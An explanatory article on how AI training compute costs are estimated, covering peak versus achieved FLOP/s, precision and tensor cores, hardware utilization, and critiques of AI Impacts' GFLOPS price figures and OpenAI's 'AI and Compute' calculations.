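# Peak and achieved FLOP/s, numeric precision and hardware utilization in estimates of AI compute cost

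## What a FLOP/s figure counts and how it becomes a cost per computation

Researchers use the cost of computation to estimate what a company spent on training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or how soon a training run of a given size will be affordable. In both cases they divide an amount of money by a number of arithmetic operations. The amount of money is often easier to determine. How many operations a dollar buys depends on conventions, and the two most important are whether an author uses a chip's advertised speed or the speed it reaches in real work, and how many bits the author assumes for each number in the calculation. Depending on these choices, correct calculations for the same chip at the same price can give costs per operation that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

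The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on a screen, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. That suits neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A neural network holds a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and both training and running it consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). NVIDIA, an American company, makes most of the GPUs that appear in estimates of AI cost.

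### Operations and speeds

A computer stores a floating-point number as a row of digits with an exponent, much as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication of two such numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast it is done. A chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for a day of 86,400 seconds performs 8.64 × 10^18 FLOP. Papers on large training runs often use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a 2022 guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, rounds this to 10^20, which is 16% too high but accurate enough for most purposes.

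The older spelling "FLOPS" blurs the distinction between an amount of computation and a speed, because the final "S" can mark a plural or stand for "per second". NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses it both ways: "TFLOPS" is a speed, in trillions of operations per second, while "FLOPS/B" is a number of operations per byte of data. Confusing the two usually gives an absurd answer, so the mistake gets noticed. The term is also ambiguous in a second way, which changes a result only by a factor of two and so tends to go unnoticed.

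A FLOP/s figure depends on whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. A neural network layer repeatedly multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum, and GPUs have a single instruction for the pair, the fused multiply-add (FMA). NVIDIA counts it as two operations. The *Achieved FLOPs* page of its developer tools documentation gives a chip's peak speed as the number of cores times the clock frequency times two, where the two comes from the FMA. Counting it as one is also defensible, since the pair takes hardly longer than a single operation on hardware with a fused unit, as Heim (2021) points out in *Transformative AI and Compute*, which also notes that authors differ on which count to use. Sevilla and colleagues warn that some profilers, programs that measure what other software does, also count one, but they chose two to match the data sheets.

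A cost estimate will be off by a factor of two if the operation count treats a multiply-add as one operation and the chip's quoted speed treats it as two, or the reverse. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, so each input vector requires 4.2 million multiply-adds, or 8.4 million FLOP. If a researcher reads "4.2 million operations" from a profiler and divides by the speed on NVIDIA's data sheet, which counts each multiply-add as two operations, the estimated time and cost will be half what they should be. The convention isn't always clear even to people who work with the hardware. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum titled *A100: 312 TMAC/s or 312 TFLOP/s*, a user asked whether the chip's 312 trillion operations per second were multiply-adds or single operations, and was told that they comprise 156 trillion additions and 156 trillion multiplications.

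### Building the peak figure of one chip

The speed on a chip's data sheet is a theoretical peak, calculated from published specifications without running a program. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, describes the calculation as multiplying the clock speed by the number of instructions each kind of component on the chip can perform per cycle, then adding the results.

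NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre GPU of 2017, makes a good specimen because it has three different peaks for AI work. In its white paper on the chip, NVIDIA (2017) gives the ingredients. The V100 contains 80 blocks of circuitry, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and each holds 64 general-purpose cores for 32-bit numbers. That makes 5,120 cores. Each can start one multiply-add per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1,530 megahertz:

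5,120 cores × 2 operations × 1.53 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is 15.7 TFLOP/s (a teraflop is a trillion FLOP) at 32-bit precision (FP32). The same cores work twice as fast with 16-bit numbers (FP16), which gives 31.4 TFLOP/s.

The third peak comes from separate circuits. Each multiprocessor also contains eight tensor cores, 640 on the whole chip, and a tensor core does one thing only: it multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third. The product of two such matrices has 16 entries, and each entry is a sum of four products, so one matrix multiplication takes 64 multiply-adds. A tensor core completes that many in every cycle:

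640 tensor cores × 64 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 1.53 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s

NVIDIA (2019) lists these same values, 15.7 TFLOP/s for FP32 and 125 TFLOP/s for tensor operations, on the data sheet for the SXM2 V100, the version that plugs into large servers. The tensor figure is about eight times the FP32 figure. Using half as many bits accounts for a factor of two, and the specialised circuit accounts for the remaining factor of four.

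The published peak for "the V100" also varies somewhat by version and data sheet. The version for an ordinary expansion slot has peaks of 14 and 112 TFLOP/s, and a later variant, the V100S, reaches 16.4 and 130. An earlier NVIDIA data sheet for the SXM2 version gave 15 and 120. That difference comes from the clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Details Volta GV100 GPU, Tesla V100 Accelerator* listed 1,455 megahertz when NVIDIA announced the chip, and at that speed the two formulas above give 14.9 and 119. An author who looks up the wrong version is therefore off by 10 or 15%, which is small compared with the discrepancies discussed next.

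The clock speed in these formulas is the boost clock, the highest speed at which the chip normally runs. A chip under a power cap runs at that speed less of the time, which is another reason its actual FLOP/s falls below the published figure. NVIDIA suggested that operators might limit the V100 to 50–60% of its 300 watts and still get 75–85% of its maximum performance, a sensible trade-off for a data centre.

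### Precision, tensor cores and sparsity

Chips can process shorter numbers faster for two reasons. First, shorter numbers need smaller multipliers. A multiplier circuit works roughly like long multiplication, digit by digit, so the number of partial products grows with the square of the number of digits. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an FP16 number has 11, so the multiplier needs about 576 partial products for FP32 and 121 for FP16. Engineers can therefore fit several small multipliers into the space of a large one. Second, a 16-bit number takes up half as many bytes as a 32-bit number, so the same wires and memory deliver twice as many numbers per second.

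On the A100, which succeeded the V100 in 2020, peak throughput doubles with each step down in precision. NVIDIA (2020) lists its tensor-core peaks as 156 TFLOP/s for TF32 (a format with the range of FP32 but fewer digits of precision), 312 for 16-bit numbers, 624 for 8-bit integers and 1,248 for 4-bit integers. Integer operations are not floating-point operations, and Heim objects to calling them "FLOP", but the usage persists.

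What does a program lose by using short numbers? With FP16 throughout, possibly everything. The format cannot represent a positive number smaller than about 6 × 10^-8, and the corrections that training applies to the weights are often tiny. They round to zero and the network stops learning. Walter and Gasca Meza (2020), in *Your ML workloads cheaper and faster with the latest GPUs*, an article for customers of Google's cloud service, warn that a network trained entirely in FP16 may not reach the accuracy it should. Their remedy is mixed precision, in which the program multiplies in 16 bits where it is safe and keeps sensitive quantities in 32. The tensor cores work this way too: they take FP16 inputs and can add up the products in FP32. Training in mixed precision usually ends at the same accuracy as training in FP32, so for most networks the speed comes nearly free. (In 2024 the Chinese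 company DeepSeek carried the same idea down to 8 bits for much of the training of its model DeepSeek-V3.)

The speedup from tensor cores has few drawbacks, but for some years it was not automatic. As late as 2020, NVIDIA described FP32 without tensor cores as the default for AI training. A researcher who changed no settings on a V100 was therefore limited to 15.7 TFLOP/s, even though the data sheet also listed a higher figure. Sevilla and colleagues asked a few PhD students about this, and most had started their training runs without trying to optimise them. Tensor cores also depend on matrices having suitable shapes, for instance dimensions in multiples of eight. For old training runs with no reported precision, their guide suggests assuming FP32 for work from before 2019 and the fastest 16-bit figure for big models from companies, which had engineers to do the tuning and compute bills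 large enough to justify it. These are reasonable guesses, but the choice between them can change the estimate by a factor of two to eight.

A V100 contains both FP32 cores and tensor cores, and the buyer pays for both. The price of the whole chip divided by its FP32 speed therefore includes the cost of tensor cores that an FP32 user leaves idle. This figure correctly describes what that user pays, but it is a poor guide to what FP32 arithmetic costs to produce, and better reporting would not change that. AI Impacts notes that the different kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip, and suspects that half-precision computation could be much cheaper on a GPU that did nothing else.

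From the A100 on, NVIDIA's data sheets also list a doubled speed for sparse computations, in which many of the weights are zero. For 16-bit numbers, the A100's data sheet gives 312 TFLOP/s and, with the footnote "With sparsity", 624. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the hardware can skip the multiplications by those zeros and finish in half the time. The 624 figure includes the skipped operations, so it is an "effective" speed, the rate a chip without this feature would need to finish in the same time. The A100 actually performs at most 312 trillion operations per second.

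The doubled figure is the wrong one to use for training. In the recipe that NVIDIA recommends, engineers first train the network with all its weights, then set half of them to zero and train a little more to recover lost accuracy. How to exploit sparsity during training without losing accuracy was still a research question when the A100 came out. The gain comes when people use the finished network, and even then it can be less than twofold. Slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, show a speed-up of 1.5 times for the language model BERT Large, but the two runs used different batch sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

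### Why real work runs slower than the peak

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only if every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Its utilization is the share of that peak it sustains on a real task, and for large training jobs this has typically been well under one half. The most common cause of low utilization is that data moves too slowly from the memory beside the processor into the arithmetic units.

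NVIDIA sets out the arithmetic in its guide. Suppose a chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time. Then a task takes as long as the slower of the two activities, and the arithmetic units stay busy only if

operations in the task ÷ bytes it moves > peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth

The V100 can move about 900 gigabytes per second to and from its main memory. Dividing its tensor cores' peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s by 900 × 10^9 bytes per second gives about 139 operations per byte. If a task performs fewer operations than that for every byte it moves, the tensor cores will sit idle part of the time.

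Large matrix multiplications exceed that threshold. When the layer from before, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, processes 512 examples at once in FP16, it performs 4.3 billion operations and moves 13.6 million bytes, most of them weights. That is 315 operations per byte. With a single example, the chip must still fetch all the weights but uses each only once, so the ratio drops to about 1. At 900 gigabytes per second, that permits 0.9 TFLOP/s, less than 1% of the peak. Other steps in a network have even lower ratios. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero and performs a quarter of an operation per byte. Such steps add little to a network's operation count, but they take time, during which the tensor cores are almost idle.

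A higher peak can therefore lower utilization. The V100's tensor cores made arithmetic eight times as fast as in FP32, but they used the same memory. From the V100 to the first A100, the tensor peak grew by a factor of 2.5 and memory bandwidth by only 73%, so the number of operations per byte needed to reach the peak rose from 139 to about 200. Utilization can fall from one generation to the next even when the newer chip does more work per second.

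Chips that work together lose further time to communication. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which must keep exchanging results. A V100 exchanges data at 300 gigabytes per second over NVIDIA's own links, a third of the speed of its memory, and at 32 gigabytes per second over a standard expansion slot. This is why Heim remarks that ten GPUs of 10 TFLOP/s each do not add up to 100 TFLOP/s.

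Utilization also falls when parts of the chip are idle. A GPU divides a task into blocks and distributes them among its multiprocessors. In NVIDIA's example, a chip with 8 multiprocessors runs 12 equal blocks in two rounds, 8 in the first and 4 in the second. Half the chip is idle in the second round, so average utilization is 75%. With thousands of blocks, the loss in the last round is negligible, but with very few it is the main loss. A task too small to occupy the chip leaves most of it idle, however favourable the task's ratio of operations to bytes. Over a whole training run, idle time also includes the hours when machines have failed or are waiting for data.

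Sevilla and colleagues measured utilization between 30% and 75% in their own tests with image-recognition networks on single GPUs. For published training runs, they recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else, though they were unsure of the best value. Their advice was for the hardware and software of 2022 and earlier, the period of most of the well-known cost estimates. Utilization figures also depend on how operations are counted, because some programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) includes these repeated operations, while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) excludes them, a distinction Google's researchers made in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM.

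### From a speed to a price

With a price per hour the rest is division:

cost per FLOP = hourly price ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The product of the last two terms is the achieved speed, so the choice of peak doesn't affect the result as long as the utilization refers to the same peak. A program that runs at 10 TFLOP/s on a V100 has a utilization of 64% against the FP32 peak and 8% against the tensor peak, and its calculated cost is the same with either pair. Multiplying the 64% by the tensor peak of 125 TFLOP/s, however, gives a speed of 80 TFLOP/s and an eighth of the true cost.

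For an owner, the hourly price is the purchase price divided by the hours of service. The purchase price may cover only the chip or a whole server, including processors, memory and network cards. AI Impacts used the price of the GPU and left out both operating costs and cloud providers' prices. Electricity adds fairly little. A V100 that draws its full 300 watts for three years uses about 7,900 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $950 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and engineers' wages are harder to estimate, and Heim suspected that they might change the result. His own calculation gives an "A100" a power draw of 6.5 kilowatts and a price of $200,000 to $300,000, but the data sheet lists a maximum of 400 watts for a single A100, so the figures must belong to a server with several chips. Using them with the speed of one chip would inflate the cost per operation several times over.

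A rental price covers all of this plus the provider's profit, so it is more complete but a poor measure of what the hardware costs. It can also lead people to compare GPUs by hourly price, which is a mistake because a GPU that costs more per hour can finish the same job for less money. Walter and Gasca Meza trained the same translation model on several GPUs rented from Google. The oldest, a K80, took 244 hours and cost about $228. A V100 took 13 hours and cost 15% as much, although the figures imply an hourly price nearly three times as high. Walter and Gasca Meza worked for Google and had a strong incentive to recommend the newer GPUs, but a gap of that size is unsurprising because the V100 has tensor cores and the K80 has none.

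### One V100 at $10,000

Suppose that a V100 costs $10,000 and runs continuously for three years. The price is illustrative and covers only the chip. Over 26,280 hours, the chip costs 38 cents an hour. In those three years, or 9.46 × 10^7 seconds, it would perform 1.18 × 10^22 operations at 125 TFLOP/s, or 1.2 × 10^18 per dollar. The table also includes the FP32 peak and shows both peaks at one-third utilization, which is within the range that Sevilla and colleagues recommend.

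| Speed assumed | TFLOP/s | FLOP per dollar | Dollars per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core peak | 125 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.85 |
| One third of tensor-core peak | 42 | 3.9 × 10^17 | 2.54 |
| FP32 peak | 15.7 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 6.73 |
| One third of FP32 peak | 5.2 | 5 × 10^16 | 20.20 |

The costs in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 24, which is a factor of 8 from precision times a factor of 3 from utilization. No real program runs at either peak, so the first and third rows are lower bounds on the cost. The second row is a reasonable estimate for a large, carefully tuned training run in mixed precision, and the fourth for a program written for FP32 and left unchanged. If the chip sits idle for half of its three years, every cost in the table doubles.

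The choice of row can introduce errors when chip time is converted into FLOP, as in the case of Image GPT, a model that completes pictures. OpenAI reported that it had trained the large version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one chip working for one day. At the price assumed here, a V100-day costs $9.13 and the whole run about $22,800. That calculation doesn't use FLOP, so conventions about FLOP don't affect it. Sevilla and colleagues converted the same 2,500 V100-days into 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% of the tensor peak.

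A reader who has only the operation count can arrive at very different costs in dollars. Using the second row of the table gives about $20,500, close to the original figure because the assumptions nearly match. Pricing the operations at the tensor peak gives $6,800. Taking a price per FLOP from a list of FP32 speeds and correcting it for a utilization of one third gives $164,000.

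## AI Impacts' 2017 estimate of the price of one GFLOPS

AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* estimated that one GFLOPS cost between $0.03 and $3 in November 2017. GFLOPS here means a billion FLOP/s, so this is the purchase price of hardware with that speed, which the buyer can run for years. Forecasters wanted such prices to estimate when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap.

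Most of the hundredfold range, from $0.03 to $3, comes from differences in convention, though the data were also poor. The $0.03 figure assumes theoretical peak performance with 32-bit numbers, while the $3 figure matches speeds that people had measured with 64-bit numbers.

### What each price includes

The estimate draws on five kinds of hardware: GPUs, general-purpose central processing units (CPUs), supercomputers, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) for neural networks, and computers rented from Amazon. GPUs have two rows because their speed depends heavily on whether they use single precision (32 bits) or double precision (64 bits, which scientific simulations often need).

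| Hardware | Dollars per GFLOPS | Price used | Speed used | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 0.03–0.30 | Card alone | Theoretical peak | Single |
| GPUs | 0.30–0.80 | Card alone | Theoretical peak | Double |
| CPUs | 0.71 | Chip alone | Geekbench benchmark | Not stated |
| TPUs | 0.95 | Three years' rent | Google's stated maximum | Unclear |
| Supercomputers | 2.94 | Whole machine | Linpack benchmark | Double |
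| Amazon's cloud | 158 | Three years' rent | Geekbench benchmark | Double |

For GPUs, AI Impacts took launch prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia. AMD's Radeon RX 580, a gaming card released in April 2017, is typical of the cheap end. It cost $199 and had a peak of 6,175 GFLOPS in single precision and 386 in double, which works out to $0.032 per GFLOPS in single precision and $0.52 in double. Games have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, and AI Impacts noted on a companion page about recent price trends that many of these processors were up to 32 times slower in double precision or apparently couldn't do it at all. Even so, the headline covers "single or double precision", and the text describes the cheapest prices in the two precisions as similar, although they differ by a factor of ten in the table.

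The spread is even wider when half precision is included. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* reproduces a list whose last entry, from October 2017, is a home-built computer with three graphics cards for about $2,050. It reaches 75 TFLOP/s in half precision, 38 in single and 2.6 in double, or $0.03, $0.05 and $0.79 per GFLOPS. The list gives only the half-precision price, $0.03, although its 2012 entry used double precision.

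AI Impacts knew that real programs run below peak speed. It understood peak figures to be "between somewhat optimistic and ten times too high", so its single-precision range runs from $0.03 at peak speed to $0.30 at a tenth of that speed. A tenth is pessimistic for neural networks. The 30–75% of peak that Sevilla and colleagues later measured on single GPUs would give $0.04 to $0.10. Only the single-precision row includes this correction. The double-precision range looks like raw peak prices, and a tenfold correction would raise its upper end to $8. The TPU price is also based on a maximum speed, with no correction. The headline range still starts at $0.03, although that figure is described as an underestimate in a comment in the table.

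The GPU prices also leave out the rest of the computer and the electricity. In 2015, AI Impacts had found that a complete server cost 36% more than the four processors inside it, and had estimated energy at around 10% of hardware costs. It based the 10% on a $5,190 server processor and a supercomputer, and the figure is much too low for cheap gaming cards. An RX 580 draws 185 watts, so three years of continuous use at AI Impacts' assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $243, more than the card itself. Including electricity raises the card's price from $0.03 to $0.07 per GFLOPS.

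The CPU row is the weakest, as AI Impacts acknowledged. Results from different versions of Geekbench, a benchmark program, differed by a factor of five, and the $0.71 figure comes from a version that gave relatively high speeds. In 2015 the group's lowest CPU price was $11 per GFLOPS, for a $175 Intel Core i5-4430 that scored 15.7 GFLOPS. The chip has four 3 GHz cores, each capable of 16 double-precision operations per cycle, so its peak is 192 GFLOPS and the test reached 8% of that. At peak speed it would have cost $0.91 per GFLOPS, already close to the 2017 figure.

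AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) found that China's Sunway TaihuLight was the cheapest of nine supercomputers, at $2.94 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts noted that this was about a hundred times the peak price of certain GPUs and did not know why, since peak and actual speed usually differ by closer to a factor of two. Most of the gap comes from a difference in precision. The supercomputer speeds were measured with Linpack, which times the solution of a large system of equations, and the rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require full 64-bit arithmetic. Compared with the double-precision GPU prices of $0.30 to $0.80, the supercomputer is only 4 to 10 times as expensive. The factor of two between peak and actual speed, plus the cost of everything in a supercomputer besides its processors, could plausibly account for that remaining difference.

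AI Impacts added TPUs to the table in February 2018. Its *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* divided the cost of renting TPUs from Google for three years ($171,000 at $6.50 an hour) by the "up to 180" TFLOP/s that Google advertised, which gave $0.95 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts could not tell which precision Google meant, and the result puzzled the group because TPUs were rumoured to be especially cheap. These TPUs multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, much as tensor cores do, so the closest comparison is a rented V100 at its tensor-core peak. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud*, an undated guide to cloud services, lists V100s at about $3.06 an hour, or $0.64 per GFLOPS over three years. The TPU looks expensive next to a gaming card mainly because its figure is a rental price.

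### Why the cloud looked a thousand times too expensive

AI Impacts concluded that cloud computing costs two to three orders of magnitude more than GPUs. Its cloud figure was based on Amazon's c4.8xlarge, a virtual server without a GPU, which cost $0.621 an hour if the customer paid for three years in advance. A user had reported that it reached 97.5 GFLOPS on DGEMM, a standard routine that multiplies matrices of 64-bit numbers, so one GFLOPS cost $0.0064 an hour. On a GPU bought and run for three years, one GFLOPS cost $0.0000034 an hour, about 1,900 times less. AI Impacts then allowed for newer hardware and for a benchmark that might understate the server's speed by a factor of ten, and the cloud still cost about 95 times as much.

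This compares a rented CPU at its measured double-precision speed with a purchased GPU at or near its single-precision peak. Some of these differences are easy to remove by calculating the CPU's peak in each precision. Geekbench records 18 cores for the Amazon server, and AWS's announcement of this type of server, *Now Available*, gives a base speed of 2.9 gigahertz. At 16 double-precision operations per core per cycle, the peak is about 835 GFLOPS, nearly nine times the benchmark result. The single-precision peak is twice that.

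| Hardware and speed used | Dollars per GFLOPS-hour | Multiple of purchased GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Rented CPU, benchmark, double precision | 6.4 × 10^-3 | 1,900 |
| Rented CPU, peak, double precision | 7.4 × 10^-4 | 220 |
| Rented CPU, peak, single precision | 3.7 × 10^-4 | 110 |
| Rented V100, peak, single precision | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 57 |
| Purchased GPU, as AI Impacts priced it | 3.4 × 10^-6 | 1 |

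The last row corresponds to about $0.09 per GFLOPS, three times the lowest peak price, and AI Impacts does not explain how it arrived at that figure. Using $0.03 instead would make every multiple about three times as large but leave the steps between the rows unchanged.

Comparing the rental and purchase prices of the same chip, without considering FLOP, is a better way to measure how much more renting costs. At the rate Cloudmaven lists, renting a V100 for three years costs about $80,400, eight times the illustrative purchase price of $10,000 in the previous section. At Amazon's lower rate for jobs that it may interrupt, the rent is $24,400, or 2.4 times the purchase price. The rest of the factor of 57 arises because a data-centre card costs about seven times as much per GFLOPS as AI Impacts' purchased GPU. GPUs were also available to rent at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Google cuts prices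 for graphics chip power on its cloud* (2017) reported that Google was charging $1.46 an hour for NVIDIA's P100.

AI Impacts noticed that overheads were unlikely to explain a factor of a hundred to a thousand. It took this as a sign that the cloud was uncompetitive, but a factor that large was a reason to doubt the comparison.

### The missing factor of 10 to 100

Two and a half years earlier, AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* had put the cheapest hardware on sale at about $3 per GFLOPS, 10 to 100 times the $0.03 to $0.30 the group found for GPUs in 2017. The group did not believe that prices had fallen nearly that far, and it attributed the difference to "error and noise". Because of this doubt, it set the top of its headline range at $3, reasoning that even if its new GPU prices were wrong, the true price should be no higher than its old estimate, which was also the price of a supercomputer.

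AI Impacts was right that progress could not explain the gap. At the rate it had found for recent GPUs, prices would have fallen by less than half. The gap also exists within 2015. The Wikipedia list includes a home-built computer from January of that year with an AMD R9 295X2 graphics card. It cost $903 and had a peak of 11.5 TFLOP/s, or $0.08 per GFLOPS.

I would put little of the gap down to error, though, because the 2015 estimate used other conventions.

 

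It counted only speeds measured with Linpack or DGEMM, which both use double precision. It also included the price of a CPU with every GPU, and six such combinations cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOPS. In double precision, the R9 295X2 runs at one eighth of its single-precision speed, which raises the price of that home-built computer from $0.08 to $0.63 per GFLOPS. The six combinations cost 5 to 7 times as much, which is within the tenfold allowance AI Impacts made for peak speeds.

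Supercomputer prices support this reading, since AI Impacts calculated them on much the same basis in 2015 and 2017 and they did not fall sharply. In 2015 it expected the German L-CSC to cost $2.39 per GFLOPS when complete, and in 2017 the cheapest supercomputer was the TaihuLight at $2.94. Recomputing the prices of the six combinations at their single-precision peaks would settle the question.

A reader commenting on the 2015 estimate made the same comparison with a more extreme figure. He cited a new $3,000 NVIDIA card at 110 TFLOP/s, which is its tensor-core peak with 16-bit inputs, and inferred that prices had dropped a hundredfold in three years.

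### An error in the hourly price

AI Impacts also converted its headline range into a price per hour, assuming three years of use, and printed $1.1 × 10^-7 to $1.1 × 10^-5 per GFLOPS-hour. This is wrong. Three years have about 26,300 hours, so the correct figures are

$0.03 ÷ 26,300 ≈ $1.1 × 10^-6 and $3 ÷ 26,300 ≈ $1.1 × 10^-4

Both printed figures are ten times too low. The 2015 estimate did the conversion correctly, giving $1.1 × 10^-13 per FLOPS-hour for hardware at $3 per GFLOPS, which equals $1.1 × 10^-4 per GFLOPS-hour. The wiki edition, AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), which the group last updated in May 2021, still has the wrong range.

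For a computer of 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million GFLOPS, the correct range is $1.10 to $110 an hour and the printed one is $0.11 to $11. AI Impacts compared such costs with a human wage of about $100 an hour. The whole printed range is far below that wage, but the top of the correct range is slightly above it.

### The price of a computer as powerful as a brain

A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s costs $30,000 at $0.03 per GFLOPS and $3 million at $3. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* includes an estimate by the researcher Eric Drexler, who compared AI programs with the brain functions they resemble and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. Other estimates on the same page range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. That is a spread of sixteen orders of magnitude, so the difference of two orders of magnitude in hardware price matters little by comparison.

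AI Impacts' first cost estimates used the 2015 price of $3 per GFLOPS. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) calculated that matching a brain's computation cost from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour, depending on the estimate of how much computation a brain performs. She expected the cost to fall to $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055 for the three levels of detail at which an earlier study had considered simulating a brain, assuming that prices fell tenfold every four years. A price of $0.03 per GFLOPS would bring each date forward by eight years. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a purchase price of $100,000 to $3 × 10^16 for the hardware. At $0.03 per GFLOPS, the lower figure would be about $1,000.

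The 2017 range went into a forecast a month later. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) asks when hardware that matches the brain will cost no more than a person. At $100 an hour, three years of a person's time come to $2.6 million, and the group put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Hardware must therefore deliver H = 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The current value, C, was 0.3 to 30 × 10^9, which is the range of $0.03 to $3 turned upside down. If C grows by a factor R each year, the wait in years is

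T = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log(R)

Assuming growth of 16% a year, the slowest rate it considered, AI Impacts got a range of −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means the date has already passed. The hundredfold range in price accounts for 31 of the 55 years between these ends, and uncertainty about the brain accounts for the other 24. The range is −14 to 10 years at $0.03 per GFLOPS and 17 to 41 years at $3, so the two don't overlap. AI Impacts warned against reading much into the width of the interval. Based partly on this calculation, it gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed.

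The $3 figure fits this calculation better because AI Impacts based its brain estimate on communication. It took the rate at which the brain passes signals between neurons and converted it into FLOP/s with a ratio it had found in eight supercomputers. The result describes a supercomputer with the brain's capacity for communication, and gaming cards at $0.03 per GFLOPS have no comparable network. At a supercomputer's price, human-level hardware was still in the future in 2017 at every growth rate AI Impacts considered. It was 17 to 41 years away with growth of 16% a year, and 4 to 11 years away with growth of 78%.

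## OpenAI's "AI and Compute", 2018

AI Impacts had estimated the cost of computing speed. To estimate the cost of future AI models, a forecaster also needs to know how many operations it takes to train one and how fast that number is growing. *AI and compute*, an influential OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez from May 2018, plotted 15 well-known AI systems and found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with the sevenfold growth expected under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

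According to the copy in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), the first version of the post gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, rounded from 3.43 for the fitted line.

### What the post counted

OpenAI tried to estimate how many operations the chips actually performed, rather than how many they could have performed at peak speed. It counted additions and multiplications as separate operations, as chip makers do on their data sheets. It ignored precision, so multiplying two 8-bit integers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. It aimed for estimates correct within a factor of 2 to 3.

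These conventions suit a study of how much arithmetic goes into a model better than a study of cost, because the post's totals don't distinguish 8-bit operations from 32-bit ones, and an 8-bit operation can cost a small fraction as much.

### Two ways to estimate the same number

The first method counts the operations in the model and needs no information about hardware. For each training example, the network first calculates an answer (the forward pass) and then works out how to change its weights to improve that answer (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. As Sevilla and colleagues explain in their guide, the program has to calculate two things for each layer, the correction to the layer's weights and the error to hand back to the layer before it, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass did. The total is therefore

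multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

The factor of 2 converts multiply-adds to FLOP, and the factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. OpenAI illustrates the method with ResNet, an image-recognition network that uses 11.4 billion multiply-adds per forward pass. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 128 epochs (runs through all the training data), which comes to 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

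The second method starts from the hardware:

number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s × training time × assumed utilization

OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, "based on our own experience", unless it had more specific information about a run. It used the first method for most systems and the second for a significant minority, and calculated both when possible.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 with which the trend begins, shows how well the two can agree. Its forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, and its training covered 1.2 million images for 90 epochs:

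0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI printed 0.0054, perhaps because it rounded along the way. For the second method, AlexNet's developers had reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI published a figure of 0.0058. The two published results differ by 7%, far less than the factor of two that OpenAI considers normal for the second method.

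### The utilization behind each double calculation

The appendix includes both calculations for five systems. Dividing the counted operations by the number the GPUs could have performed at peak speed in the same time gives each run's utilization, if all the inputs are right. The table shows this utilization twice, first using OpenAI's printed totals and then using totals recalculated from the factors OpenAI lists.

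| System | Task | At peak speed (petaflop/s-days) | Counted, as printed | Implied utilization | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0174 | 0.0054 | 31% | 32% |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.28 | 0.085 | 30% | 46% |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.306 | 0.098 | 32% | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.48 | 0.30 | 63% | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks | 94.1 | 22 | 23% | 24% |

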